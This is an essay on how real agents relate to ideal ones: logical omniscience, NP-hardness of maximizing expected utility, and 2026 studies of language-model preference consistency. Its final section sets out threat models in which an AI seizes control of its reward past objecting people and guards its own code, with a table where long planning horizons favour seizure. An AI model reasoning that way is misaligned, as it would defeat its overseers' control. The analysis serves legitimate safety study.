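If an agent has beliefs about n propositions, each true or false, there are 2ⁿ possible combinations. Ten propositions give 1,024, and 300 give about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. There are shortcuts in special cases, such as 300 unrelated coin tosses, where one probability per coin is enough. But most things people have beliefs about are related, often in ways that are hard to see.

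Consistency requires the agent to see every logical relation among propositions, a requirement philosophers call logical omniscience. The agent must give every logical truth a probability of 1, however complicated it is, because a logical truth holds under every possible combination of truth values. For a formula about 300 propositions, the obvious check is to go through all 2³⁰⁰ combinations, since a single exception would mean that the formula isn't a logical truth.

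Once the propositions include arithmetic, no program can meet the requirement. Suppose a program could calculate a consistent probability for every statement of arithmetic, with probability 1 for the usual axioms. We could then build it into another program, D, which works out the probability of the statement "D prints 1". If the probability is at least 1/2, D prints 0, and otherwise it prints 1. (Programmers know how to make a program refer to its own code.)

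D always finishes, and a record of its run can be turned into a proof from the axioms that it printed what it did. A consistent believer who is certain of the axioms must also be certain of whatever they prove. If D prints 1, the probability of "D prints 1" must therefore be 1, but D prints 1 only when that probability is below 1/2. If D prints 0, the probability must be 0, but D prints 0 only when it is at least 1/2. Both cases are contradictory, so the supposed program can't exist. A program that calculated the probabilities only to within 0.1 would lead to the same contradiction.

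A perfect maximizer is an ordinary program in one domain and uncomputable in another. Between these extremes are finite problems that a program could solve in principle, but perhaps only after billions of years.

### Two errors that cancel

If an agent can't reach the ideal, the natural advice is to get as close as possible. Suppose a gamble pays 100 with probability 0.2, so it is worth 20. An agent thinks the probability is 0.1 and the prize is 200. The two errors cancel, and it also values the gamble at 20. This table shows what happens if someone corrects only one of the errors:

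| Beliefs | Estimated value | If the gamble costs 25 | If it costs 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both wrong (0.1 and 200) | 20 | Declines, rightly | Accepts, rightly |
| Only the probability corrected (0.2 and 200) | 40 | Accepts, losing 5 on average | Accepts, rightly |
| Only the prize corrected (0.1 and 100) | 10 | Declines, rightly | Declines, giving up 5 on average |
| Both correct (0.2 and 100) | 20 | Declines, rightly | Accepts, rightly |

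Each single correction brings the agent closer to the truth and makes one of its decisions worse.

The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published a general theorem about this in 1956. An economy has to satisfy many conditions to be fully efficient. They showed that if it can't satisfy one of them, the best achievable result, the "second best", usually requires breaking some of the others too. For example, a monopolist produces less than a competitive industry would, while a factory that pollutes for free produces too much. If a monopolist owns the factory, the two distortions partly offset each other, and breaking up the monopoly could increase pollution enough to leave everyone worse off.

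Although not every step towards the ideal is guaranteed to help, being close to it limits how much an agent can lose. If an agent's estimate for every option is within 1 point of the truth, the option it picks is at most 2 points worse than the best one, because it can overrate its choice by at most 1 point and underrate the best option by at most 1. If the largest error shrinks to zero, so does the largest possible loss. For a fixed problem with a fixed list of options, the maximizer with true beliefs is therefore a benign ideal, although real agents may do worse for a while as they approach it.

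An ideal can also be useful to people who don't plan to approach it. According to Mäki, some idealizations serve as benchmarks, and researchers describe and explain the world by how it deviates from them. For example, an economist can measure how far a household is from maximizing expected utility without advising it to remove each deviation it can.

### Moving towards consistency along the right line

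The agent in the gambling example was consistent throughout, but it was wrong about the facts. The results for inconsistent beliefs are more encouraging. The philosophers Glauber De Bona and Julia Staffel proved some of them in *Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters* (2017), which compares a measure of how inconsistent a set of beliefs is with a measure of how accurate it is.

Suppose someone gives rain a probability of 0.9 and no rain a probability of 0.4. These add up to 1.3 instead of 1. A common way to score accuracy is to square the difference between each probability and the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0, and add the squares. Lower scores are better.

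| Beliefs | Rain | No rain | Score if it rains | Score if it doesn't | Price of both tickets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.170 | 1.170 | 1.30 |
| Halfway to the nearest consistent pair | 0.825 | 0.325 | 0.136 | 1.136 | 1.15 |
| Nearest consistent pair | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 1.125 | 1.00 |
| Another consistent pair | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.320 | 0.720 | 1.00 |

Moving straight towards the nearest consistent pair improves the score whether or not it rains, and stopping halfway brings most of the improvement. The move also reduces the sure loss from buying both tickets, from 0.30 to 0.15 at the halfway point and to zero at the end. The pair in the last row is just as consistent, but it is less accurate than the starting beliefs if it rains.

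De Bona and Staffel show that, for suitable measures of accuracy and inconsistency, a step in the right direction always guarantees an improvement like this. They also find that the two measures aren't equivalent, so less inconsistent beliefs aren't always more accurate. According to Konek's (2022) summary in *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value*, Staffel's book *Unsettled Thoughts* shows that inconsistent beliefs can always be nudged in some way that is guaranteed to make them both more accurate and less open to Dutch books. Konek thinks the argument needs a small adjustment before it explains why the nudged beliefs are better at representing the world and guiding action.

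The example also shows that improving the total score does not always improve decisions. Suppose the true chance of rain is 0.9, and a ticket that pays 1 if it rains costs 0.80. The agent initially values the ticket at 0.9 and rightly buys it. After moving to the nearest consistent pair, it values the ticket at 0.75, declines it, and gives up an average gain of 0.10. The guarantee covers the total score for both beliefs, but this decision depended only on the belief about rain, which was correct before the move.

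Inconsistency also makes it unclear how to learn. The standard rule is that after finding out B, your new probability for A should be your old probability for "A and B" divided by your old probability for B. If someone inconsistently gave "A and B" a probability of 0.3 and B a probability of 0.2, the rule would give A a probability of 1.5. *Updating Incoherent Credences* (De Bona and Staffel 2021) extends the Dutch book argument, one of the main arguments for the standard rule, to find what a good plan for learning looks like when the starting beliefs are inconsistent.

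### Why approximating can be as hard as getting it right

Finding the nearest consistent beliefs is easy for a statement and its negation. For complicated statements, nobody knows a method that is always quick.

Computer scientists call a method quick, or tractable, if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the problem. The class P contains the problems that a program can solve quickly, and NP contains those whose solutions a program can check quickly. Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. We can check a proposed group by looking up 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a method for finding one that is much faster than trying all the groups.

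A problem is NP-hard if a quick way to solve it would give us a quick way to solve every problem in NP. Another standard example is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for a list of variables can satisfy a set of requirements, each of the form "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". Checking beliefs for consistency is at least as hard, because we could write the requirements as one long statement, and giving that statement a probability of 1 is consistent exactly when some choice of values satisfies them all.

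Cognitive scientists who describe the mind as a probability calculator often answer the objection that the calculations are intractable by saying that the mind only approximates them. Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij (2011), in *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure*, argue that this doesn't solve the problem. They discuss finding the most probable explanation for some observations. A doctor considering 30 conditions, any number of which a patient might have, has to find the most likely of about a billion combinations.

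Finding the most probable combination of values in a Bayesian network is NP-hard, and so is finding one whose probability is close to the highest, or even at least some fixed value such as 1%. According to Kwisthout's *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks* (2016), sampling doesn't help in general either.

Yet programs that approximate such calculations often run fast and do well. Kwisthout and colleagues attribute this to the kinds of problems people give them. Suppose there are 100 conditions, but each depends directly only on the one before it, and each symptom depends on a single condition. This simple structure lets the program work along the chain, keeping only the best explanation so far in which the latest condition is present and the best in which it is absent. Each step requires at most four comparisons, so about 400 comparisons replace a search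 through the 10³⁰ combinations, and the answer is exact. Without such a structure, accepting an approximate answer might not help.

Bales argues that maximizing expected utility is intractable if the agent distinguishes states of the world finely enough. Lumping states together makes it tractable, but the agent may then miss differences that matter. An agent that only chooses "as if" it were using the formula faces the same difficulty, because to always make the right choices it would somehow have to solve the same hard problem.

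### Consistent choices or good ones

Camara applies the same mathematics to people who face many choices at once. An investor who can accept or reject each of 40 assets has about a trillion possible portfolios, though a list of the assets fits on one page. Camara assumes only that the time a person needs to choose grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the list.

In one of the examples, a coin is tossed once, and for each of two fruits you choose between a ticket that gives you the fruit on heads and one that gives it to you on tails. You can eat only one fruit before they spoil, and you don't mind which. You should pick heads for one and tails for the other, so that you always get a fruit. But if you consider each fruit separately, its two tickets look equally good, so you may pick heads for both and get nothing half the time.

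This is easy to avoid with two fruits, but it can become hard if the coin is replaced by a wheel with several equal sectors, each with a requirement such as "A is true or B is false". For each variable, you choose a "true" ticket or a "false" ticket, which pays in every sector whose requirement it satisfies. You still want only at least one payment. Your chance of getting it equals the share of requirements that your choices satisfy, so the best set of tickets satisfies as many requirements as possible. With two variables, the four requirements "A or B", "A or not B", "not A or B" and "not A or not B" can't all hold, and your best chance is 3/4. With hundreds of variables, finding the best choice is a well-known NP-hard problem.

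Camara proves that the same thing happens for every utility function that treats the separate outcomes as interchangeable, unless it is a sum of separate utilities. So if P ≠ NP, a perfect maximizer whose choices are tractable must act as though each decision could be made alone. If such a maximizer were an investor who cared only about total income, they would have to be indifferent between $100 for certain and an even chance of $200 or nothing, and few investors are. According to the theorem, anyone more cautious than this who still chooses in reasonable time can't be maximizing expected utility in every possible set of choices.

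Camara's last main result bears on whether to imitate the ideal. Suppose someone's real aim is one of these hard ones, such as getting at least one fruit. She could still fit the axioms perfectly by maximizing some simpler utility function. But for many aims, including the fruit example, no tractable and perfectly consistent way of choosing can guarantee her any fixed share, even 1%, of the best possible result.

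She can get such a guarantee if she gives up consistency. She could go through the tickets in order, each time taking the one that pays in the most sectors not already covered. On the wheel, this always achieves at least half of the best possible chance. With the two fruits, she picks heads and then tails, which is perfect. But no expected-utility maximizer with a continuous utility function would make the same choices across all possible menus.

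This is a severe form of the second-best problem. A person can satisfy the axioms exactly and fail badly at getting what she wants, or break them and do fairly well. But the result concerns guarantees over every possible set of options, and people may rarely face the worst sets, so a consistent chooser could do well in an ordinary shop.

### Which assumptions still stand

These problems are provably NP-hard, but the conclusion that no quick method exists also requires P ≠ NP, which nobody has proved. In a 2018 poll that Camara cites, 88% of theoretical computer scientists believed P ≠ NP. Fortnow wrote on 3 December 2026 that P versus NP is now the biggest open problem in mathematics, and that he doesn't expect AI to settle it soon.

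Some of Camara's results rely on stronger assumptions, one of which has turned out to be false:

| Conclusion | What it assumes | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No quick general way to find or approximate the most probable explanation | P ≠ NP | Open |
| Tractable maximizers with interchangeable outcomes decide each thing separately | P ≠ NP | Open |
| For many aims, tractable choices can't be both consistent and nearly best | No quick method for 3-SAT, even with a short hint for each length of problem | Open |
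| Tractable maximizers in general link their decisions only in limited ways | 3-SAT takes exponential time, even with such hints | Refuted |

The last row covers outcomes that aren't interchangeable. For instance, someone choosing a home, sunscreen and a winter coat can work out the best sunscreen and coat for each possible location, then choose the location. Camara proved that maximizing expected utility is tractable if the links between decisions are limited in roughly this way. Camara also proved that it is intractable otherwise, assuming a version of the exponential time hypothesis.

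In its basic form, this hypothesis was that every method for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps on n variables, for some fixed c above zero. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted it. Fortnow's post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that the exponent in the new algorithm's running time grows like n log log n/√(log n). This grows more slowly than n, so for any c above zero, the algorithm takes fewer than 2^(cn) steps once n is large enough. Camara's version of the hypothesis also covered methods that use hints, but the algorithm refutes that version too because it works without them.

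Camara's theorem is still valid as a conditional, but its assumption is false, so it no longer supports its conclusion. The conclusion could still be true, and Camara had already written that it was unclear whether the proof needed such a strong assumption. The third row of the table is unaffected, since the new algorithm's running time still grows far faster than any fixed power of n.

The refutation also makes no difference to what real agents can calculate. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that the faster version of the algorithm just tries every possibility unless a problem has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. No computer could store such a problem. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the method that practical programs already use for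 this kind of problem. Those programs solve many large problems quickly, but their speed again depends on the structure of the problems people give them.

### Ideals designed to be reachable

Some theorists have responded by changing the ideal so that a program can meet it. Logical induction, which treats probabilities as prices in a betting market, does this for beliefs about mathematics. A logically omniscient agent gives a probability of 0 or 1 to each of the statements that the millionth digit of π is a 7, that the ten-millionth is, that the hundred-millionth is, and so on. But if no quick betting strategy can predict these digits better than chance, the market's prices for the statements whose digits nobody has calculated yet will approach 10%. If the prices stayed at 15%, a trader could keep selling tickets that pay $1 if the digit is a 7. The trader would make an average of 5 cents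 on each ticket, and the total profit would grow without limit.

The prices can be inconsistent on any given day, but Garrabrant and colleagues prove that each statement's price eventually settles and that the settled prices are consistent. The omniscient believer about arithmetic is therefore a limit that a real program approaches. As with Solomonoff induction, nobody can calculate how close the program is. If we could always work out when a price was within 0.1 of its final value, we could use those prices in program D and get the same contradiction.

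In 1995, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed an ideal for actions called bounded optimality. They fix a machine, the environments it may face and their probabilities, and a way of scoring the results. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program for that machine has a higher expected score. A machine with finite memory can hold only finitely many programs, so at least one must be bounded-optimal. Nostalgebraist's complaint that real agents usually can't follow an ideal rule doesn't apply here, because the machine can run that program.

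Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a machine sorts letters arriving once a second. One method of reading an address takes 0.2 seconds and is right 80% of the time, another takes 0.9 seconds and is right 95% of the time, and a third takes 5 seconds and is always right. The third method is the ideal reader, but it is too slow for this machine, so the second is the best of the three. On a machine five times as fast, the third method finishes just in time and becomes the best. On a machine only four times as fast, it would still take 1.25 seconds, so starting it would gain nothing.

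If the deadline is unknown, the machine can run versions that take 1 second, then 2, then 4, and so on, and use the last one that finished. If someone interrupts it after 14 seconds, it has finished the 4-second version and is partway through the 8-second one. The last finished version has always had at least about a quarter of the total time, so on a machine four times as fast, the schedule does about as well as a program given the deadline in advance. Russell and Subramanian use this kind of reasoning to define a looser standard. A program meets it if running on a machine faster by some fixed factor would make up for the program's shortcomings on all sufficiently hard problems.

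Bounded optimality moves much of the difficulty from the agent to its designer, who has to specify the probabilities and scores and then find the best program among a vast number. This may be harder than any problem the program will face. The definition also doesn't require the best program to satisfy the axioms of expected utility. A perfect maximizer is bounded-optimal for noughts and crosses on a modern computer, but for choices like the tickets on the wheel, the best program that fits on a real machine may well be inconsistent.

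## What experiments show about AI systems and the two ideals

Nobody can calculate what AIXI would do, so researchers compare AI systems with a substitute they can calculate, and what a result means depends on which substitute they used. Tests of expected utility are more direct. Experimenters repeatedly ask a language model to choose between two options and check whether one set of values could account for its choices.

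### Systems built or trained to resemble AIXI

Joel Veness and colleagues described the agent that learned a simple Pac-Man in *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009; journal version 2011). According to a shorter paper on the same work, *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010), the agent largely preserves AIXI's generality. That claim seems generous, because the agent's context trees use only a limited number of recent bits, while AIXI considers every program. The games showed that the agent could learn to score well, but they couldn't show that it played as AIXI would.

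In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) tried to teach neural networks Solomonoff induction. They wrote random programs in a tiny programming language, ran each for up to 1,000 steps, and trained the networks to predict the output one symbol at a time. To predict as well as possible, a network would have to weigh all the programs that could have produced the symbols so far. Perfect training would therefore produce Solomonoff's mixture with limits on the programs' length and running time.

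The researchers also trained networks on two other kinds of data. They used several network designs, including the transformer, which today's language models use, and the older LSTM.

| Data | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sequences from random context trees | The best possible predictions, which a computer can calculate | The largest transformer matched them and the largest LSTM came close |
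| 15 tasks such as reversing a string | The right answers | Larger networks did better, and the largest transformer did best |
| Outputs of random programs | An upper limit on the ideal's total loss | All the networks did better than the limit |

The first result is good evidence that a network can learn to average over many hypotheses, but the hypotheses were context trees. The last result is closer to Solomonoff induction and harder to interpret. A predictor's loss is the number of bits needed to compress the output using its predictions. If a 100-bit program produced the output, Solomonoff induction loses at most 100 bits. A network that loses 80 bits does better than this upper limit, but the ideal might lose 79 bits or only 20, because every other program that prints the same output also lowers its loss.

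The researchers trained the networks on sequences of 256 symbols, then tested them on sequences of 1,024. The transformers did poorly on the longer sequences, and the LSTMs did best. Solomonoff's predictor would have kept learning. Training on random programs also made the transformers only slightly more accurate on the 15 tasks. Grau-Moya and colleagues say they can't guarantee that their networks have the universality of the ideal.

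### Close on average, but far off in rare cases

A network with almost the same average loss as the ideal predictor could still predict very differently in some environments. Li and Teng (2026) prove this in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* by changing the ideal predictor's behavior only after one rare opening sequence, where it treats each of the next several thousand bits as a coin toss.

Suppose the ideal gives that beginning a probability of one in a million, and the changed predictor guesses blindly for the next 10,000 bits. Each blind guess adds at most one bit of loss, so the average total loss rises by at most 10,000 divided by a million, or 0.01 bits. No ordinary test would detect so small a rise. But in an environment that always produces the rare beginning, the predictor guesses blindly 10,000 times.

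Li and Teng show that, for infinitely many environments, the possible damage doubles with each extra bit in the environment's shortest program. The extra error stays small when averaged over all environments, each weighted as in the mixture. Their theorem also covers changes in how common the environments are. If some become up to a thousand times as common in use as in training, the part of the error limit that comes from imperfect training grows a thousandfold.

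This result shows that such a failure is possible, though real networks may not fail this way. But it means a steadily falling average loss can't show that a system is approaching the ideal everywhere.

### Which functions a network favours

In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023; published in *Nature Communications* in 2025), Chris Mingard and colleagues studied networks that compute yes-or-no functions. According to Sterkenburg, they set a network's internal numbers at random and examined how likely each function was to result. A function with seven yes-or-no inputs gives an answer for each of 128 input combinations, so we can write it as a list of 128 bits. There are about 3 × 10³⁸ such lists. If they were all equally likely, the function that always answers "no" would almost never appear. In the networks, simple functions like this one are far more likely than complicated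 ones.

Mingard and colleagues compared these probabilities with each list's complexity, measured by Lempel-Ziv compression, which shortens data by finding repeated stretches. The probability roughly halved for each extra unit of complexity, as a program's weight does in Solomonoff's mixture.

But Lempel-Ziv complexity can be very different from the length of the shortest program. A short random-number program can print millions of bits with no useful repeats. Lempel-Ziv would rate these bits as highly complex, while Solomonoff's mixture would give them a relatively large weight because the program is short. A network that behaves like this compressor could therefore be far from the ideal. By Sterkenburg's argument, we can also describe any computable predictor as an approximation to the ideal on some computer.

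The experiment also doesn't show that preferring simplicity makes predictions good. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), a paper on the usual way of training networks, points out that this preference may help with structured data but will probably hurt when the data are more random.

To show that AI systems are approaching Solomonoff induction, researchers would have to choose a universal computer in advance and test successive systems on sequences from ever longer programs, including rare ones. For each sequence, the system's total loss should stop growing once it has learned the pattern and stay within a fixed margin of the program's length. None of these experiments tested systems this way. No finite set of tests could prove convergence, but a system whose loss kept growing on a simple pattern would be clear evidence against it.

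### Choices that fit a single ranking

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500. The outcomes ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The researchers presented each selected pair several times in both orders. They then looked for values that would explain the answers. They gave each outcome an average value and a spread, because a model doesn't always give the same answer.

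The fitted values predicted the choices of larger models more accurately, and larger models also answered more decisively. Another test measured how often choices form a circle, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. Someone with these preferences can fall victim to a money pump, in which they pay a little each time to swap C for B, B for A and then A for C, and end up with what they had at the start and less money. If a model chose by tossing coins, a quarter of all groups of three options would form a circle. In the largest models, fewer than 1% did.

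More capable models also came closer to the expected-utility rule for gambles. Under this rule, a model that values getting $100 at 1 and getting nothing at 0 should value an even chance of $100 at 0.5. The researchers then asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted value just over 60% of the time. Smaller models did so less often, but even for the largest models, the fitted values don't explain many of the answers.

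One of the trends may lead away from the ideal. As models grew, their choices between money now and money later fit a hyperbolic curve better, as human choices often do. One such curve divides the value of a sum that arrives in n months by n + 1. On this curve, $1,000 now beats $1,500 in a month, which counts as only $750. But $1,000 in 12 months counts as $77 and loses to $1,500 in 13 months, which counts as $107. An agent that kept using this rule would plan to wait for the larger sum, then take the smaller one when the year was up. Mazeika and colleagues instead interpret the curve as a sign that large models give considerable weight to the long term.

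In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) later tested 20 models from ten providers. Each model chose between two questions or two work tasks and then had to begin on its choice. More capable models again had stronger preferences and fewer circular preferences. They were also more likely to choose the shorter version of a tedious task, such as alphabetical sorting, relative to a creative one.

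Several models strongly tended to pick the option in a particular position. Wang and colleagues estimated this effect and removed it before scoring the preferences, which is sensible if the aim is to find out which tasks a model favours. But an ideal agent wouldn't have this tendency. Someone who controlled the order of the options could use it to get a real agent to swap one option for another until it was back where it started.

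### How averaging can create a ranking

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models, including GPT-5.2, which of two moral violations was worse, and examined the answers before any averaging. The violations covered seven principles, such as loyalty and avoiding physical harm, at six levels of severity. They presented each pair in both orders, which made 12 sets of choices per model and 60 in all.

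In 36 of the 60 sets, a single ranking matched the model's more likely choice in every pair. Random choices among seven items would fit a ranking only about once in 400 sets. But the models gave at least 90% probability to every choice in the ranking in only 8 sets, 6 of them from GPT-5.2. Reversing the order of the options changed the ranking, or where it failed, in 26 of 30 cases.

When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models had a complete ranking. For three of them, it matched none of the rankings in the separate sets. A made-up example shows how this can happen:

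| Wording | A over B | B over C | A over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 60% | 40% |
| Second | 40% | 45% | 90% |
| Average | 65% | 52.5% | 65% |

With the first wording, the model usually picks A over B, B over C and C over A. The second wording reverses this cycle. Averaging over the two wordings gives the ranking A, B, C, but the model doesn't follow that ranking under either one.

Averaging can also make consistent rankings look inconsistent. Suppose a model answers from the ranking A, B, C a third of the time, from B, C, A another third, and from C, A, B the rest. It then picks A over B two thirds of the time, and picks B over C and C over A equally often.

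In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) think something like this explains many of the circles. They asked seven models to compare jokes, potential victims of a runaway car, the populations of cities and the half-lives of atoms. Suppose a model has one ranking, and the same amount of random noise affects every item. If it usually picks A over B and B over C, it should pick A over C at least as often as it makes either of the other two choices. The models broke this rule too often for chance to explain, even when the wording and order stayed the same. A mixture of several rankings often predicted their choices better than a single ranking did.

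Chawla and colleagues present this as evidence against the single scale of values in "Utility Engineering". I think the evidence is only partial, because "Utility Engineering" let the values of some outcomes be noisier than others. If A and B have steady values of 2 and 1, while C averages 0 but varies with a standard deviation of 10, a model will nearly always pick A over B but will pick A over C only 58% of the time. These choices break the rule even though they come from a single ranking. Some of the models' choices do rule out a single ranking. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

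A model doesn't necessarily have several sets of values just because it takes several rankings to describe its answers. Chawla and colleagues needed the equivalent of almost five rankings to describe how the small model OLMo 3 7B compared city populations. Cities have only one correct order by population, so the model probably just didn't know it well.

These results conflict with the earlier ones less than they seem to. The choice between a parrot and a large fall in world poverty is easy, so a model can make it the same way every time. Wasson and colleagues compared violations of similar severity, where small influences can change the choice. They also recorded the first word of each answer without letting the models reason. Models that reason before answering might be more consistent.

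Models' estimates of what other people want are also inconsistent. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked six models to estimate what a person would pay for flights, apartments and hotels. Someone who would pay $300 for one flight and $250 for another should pay $50 to switch from the second to the first. The models' estimates often did not add up this way, which matters for any assistant that uses them to make choices on someone's behalf.

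### Offering models what they chose

An expected-utility maximizer would work harder if success led to something it valued more. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this on seven newer models. They first repeated the method of "Utility Engineering" with choices about policies and saving the lives of different groups. The fitted values predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting, so the consistency found in the "Utility Engineering" study wasn't limited to its models.

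Next, each model wrote essays, grant proposals, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. If its entry won, a sponsor would fund either an outcome the model had ranked highly or one it had ranked low. Other models judged pairs of entries without knowing which entry had the better prize. The entry with the better prize won 51.2% of the time (uncertainty range 48.7% to 53.6%), so the prize made no detectable difference.

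The models could have done better work, since their entries won 76.8% of the time when the instructions simply urged them to make an effort. They also responded to the prizes to some extent, because their work got worse when winning would fund something harmful. They may not have believed in the sponsor, or may have thought that extra effort would hardly change their chance of winning. Even so, a model can rank outcomes very consistently without the ranking visibly affecting the quality of its work.

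### Errors on longer tasks

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether capable models fail by steadily pursuing the wrong thing or by behaving erratically. They usually gave a model the same problem at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much the answers scatter around their average. "Error-incoherence" is the share of the error that comes from variance. The problems included science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. The models included Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, all from 2025.

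Variance made up a larger share of the error when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Models usually reason for longer on harder questions, so difficulty could explain this. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* objects that sorting questions by reasoning length leaves the conclusion uncertain. But Hägele and colleagues also compared long and short attempts at the same problem. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but variance still made up a larger share of their error. This rules out question difficulty as the explanation, although a model may reason for longer because an attempt has already gone wrong.

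Model size had mixed effects. In the Qwen3 family, variance made up a smaller share of larger models' error on easy questions and often a larger share on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small transformers to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As network size increased, bias fell much faster than variance, so the networks seemed to learn which point to aim for before they learned to reach it reliably.

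Variance's share of the error can be misleading. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10, while a large one has 0.02 and 0.04. Variance makes up 25% of the small model's error and 67% of the large one's, so the large model counts as more "incoherent" even though its answers vary less. The blogger RobertM makes this objection in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, adding that a rock is perfectly coherent by this definition. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, replied that he trusts measured trends more than thought experiments to predict how superintelligent systems will fail. A commenter on RobertM's post, apparently another author, accepted that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for such systems.

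The amount of variance matters more than its share of the error when comparing an AI system with a perfect maximizer. Bias is ambiguous, because a maximizer with the wrong goal would have a large bias and very little variance, but so could a system that had learned something false.

### Why both trends can be real

A model can become more consistent in its choices and still fail erratically on long tasks, partly because small errors add up. If a system takes the right step 99% of the time and can't correct its mistakes, it will get through 10 steps without an error 90% of the time, 100 steps 37% of the time, and 500 steps less than 1% of the time. At 99.9% reliability, it will get through 500 steps 61% of the time, but the problem will return on longer tasks.

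This calculation is too pessimistic for a system that can notice and fix its errors. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several answers to the same question reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers. How much correction helps depends on the task. An agent that writes code can run tests and try again, but an agent that sends an email or a payment usually can't take it back.

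The two kinds of experiment also measure different abilities. When a model chooses between two described outcomes, someone else has already worked out the options. To pursue an outcome over a long task, the model has to find its own options, predict where they lead, and keep the same aim while its circumstances change. Wang and colleagues came closer to testing this by making models start on the work they chose, but cut off the longer tasks after 300 tokens, or roughly 200 words.

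To find out whether AI systems are approaching the perfect maximizer, researchers could first estimate a system's values and probabilities from one set of choices. They could then give it long tasks in which its actions affect the same outcomes, and measure how much of the best achievable expected value it obtains, judged by those values and probabilities. They would need to repeat this with different wordings and successive generations of models. If the shortfall shrank towards zero even as the tasks got longer, that would be evidence that the systems were approaching the ideal. If it levelled off, they could be improving without approaching it.

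None of these studies made that measurement. Mazeika and colleagues estimated values but used short questions. Hägele and colleagues used longer tasks but measured success by goals the experimenters had chosen. Zhou and Ackerman connected a model's own values to its work and found no effect. The tasks would also need to include cases where the system's estimated values conflict with its instructions, because otherwise a perfect maximizer and a system that reliably does what people ask could behave identically.

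## Which conclusions about advanced AI survive without the ideal

A conclusion about an ideal agent carries over to real AI if it holds for every sufficiently good agent that people could build, preferably with a numerical threshold for "sufficiently good". The frictionless slope passes this test because we can calculate how low the friction must be for any accuracy we want. Earman's principle, which discounts effects that disappear along with the idealization, is similar but doesn't require a threshold. Without one, a conclusion could be true of all sufficiently good agents but not apply to any agent that fits on a computer.

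Three well-known arguments about advanced AI start from ideal agents. Their respective conclusions are that such an AI would seize control of its reward, that it would maximize expected utility, and that beings in simulated universes could manipulate its predictions.

### Taking control of the reward

AIXI receives its reward through an input channel, and its formula doesn't depend on what produces the signal. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) gave agents modelled on AIXI a "delusion box", a device that can change the agent's inputs before they arrive. In each cycle the agent sends an action to the world and a program to the box. At first the box passes everything on unchanged, but the agent can program it to deliver the maximum reward of 1 every time.

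Suppose the agent gives a probability of P to the box's existence and expects an average reward of r if the box exists and it leaves it alone. Using the box is worth at least P. Leaving it alone is worth at most Pr + (1 − P), even if a world without a box always gives a reward of 1. The agent therefore uses the box once

P > 1/(2 − r)

If r is 0.5, this happens once the agent is more than 67% sure that the box exists.

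Ring and Orseau don't assume that their agents are computable, but this step only compares two estimates. If each estimate can be wrong by up to 0.05, the threshold rises from 67% to 73%. So the conclusion also holds for agents with imperfect estimates, and we can calculate how accurate those estimates have to be.

Unlimited computing power isn't enough to produce this behaviour either. Ring and Orseau also considered an agent with the same computing power that seeks knowledge instead of reward, meaning that it tries to rule out as many hypotheses about its world as it can. They argue that it wouldn't keep using the box, because it would learn little from signals it had written itself.

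They then let the world change the agent's code. AIXI can't represent its own code, which causes the anvil problem, so they placed the agent's code inside the world and had an imaginary, infinitely fast computer run it. In a simple case where the only alternative code is a program that earns nothing, the perfect reward-seeker behaves exactly like an agent that cares only about keeping its code intact.

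The proof relies on the agent being perfect, since it treats any reward below 1 as a sign that the code has changed. A weaker version doesn't need this assumption, because the agent can earn at most 1 per cycle, and only while its code is intact. If its expected total reward is within 5 of the maximum, then the expected number of cycles with its code intact must also be within 5 of the maximum.

### How far ahead the agent looks

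An agent gives up nothing to program the box, while a real system that tried to seize its reward would have to get past people who object. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a system gets a reward of 0.8 per step from honest work. Trying to seize its reward would take 1,000 steps with no reward and would succeed 90% of the time. From then on, the system would get 1 per step if it had succeeded and nothing if it had failed.

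| Steps the system plans for | Expected reward from working | Expected reward from seizing control |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,000 | 3,600 |
| 9,000 | 7,200 | 7,200 |
| 1,000,000 | 800,000 | 899,100 |

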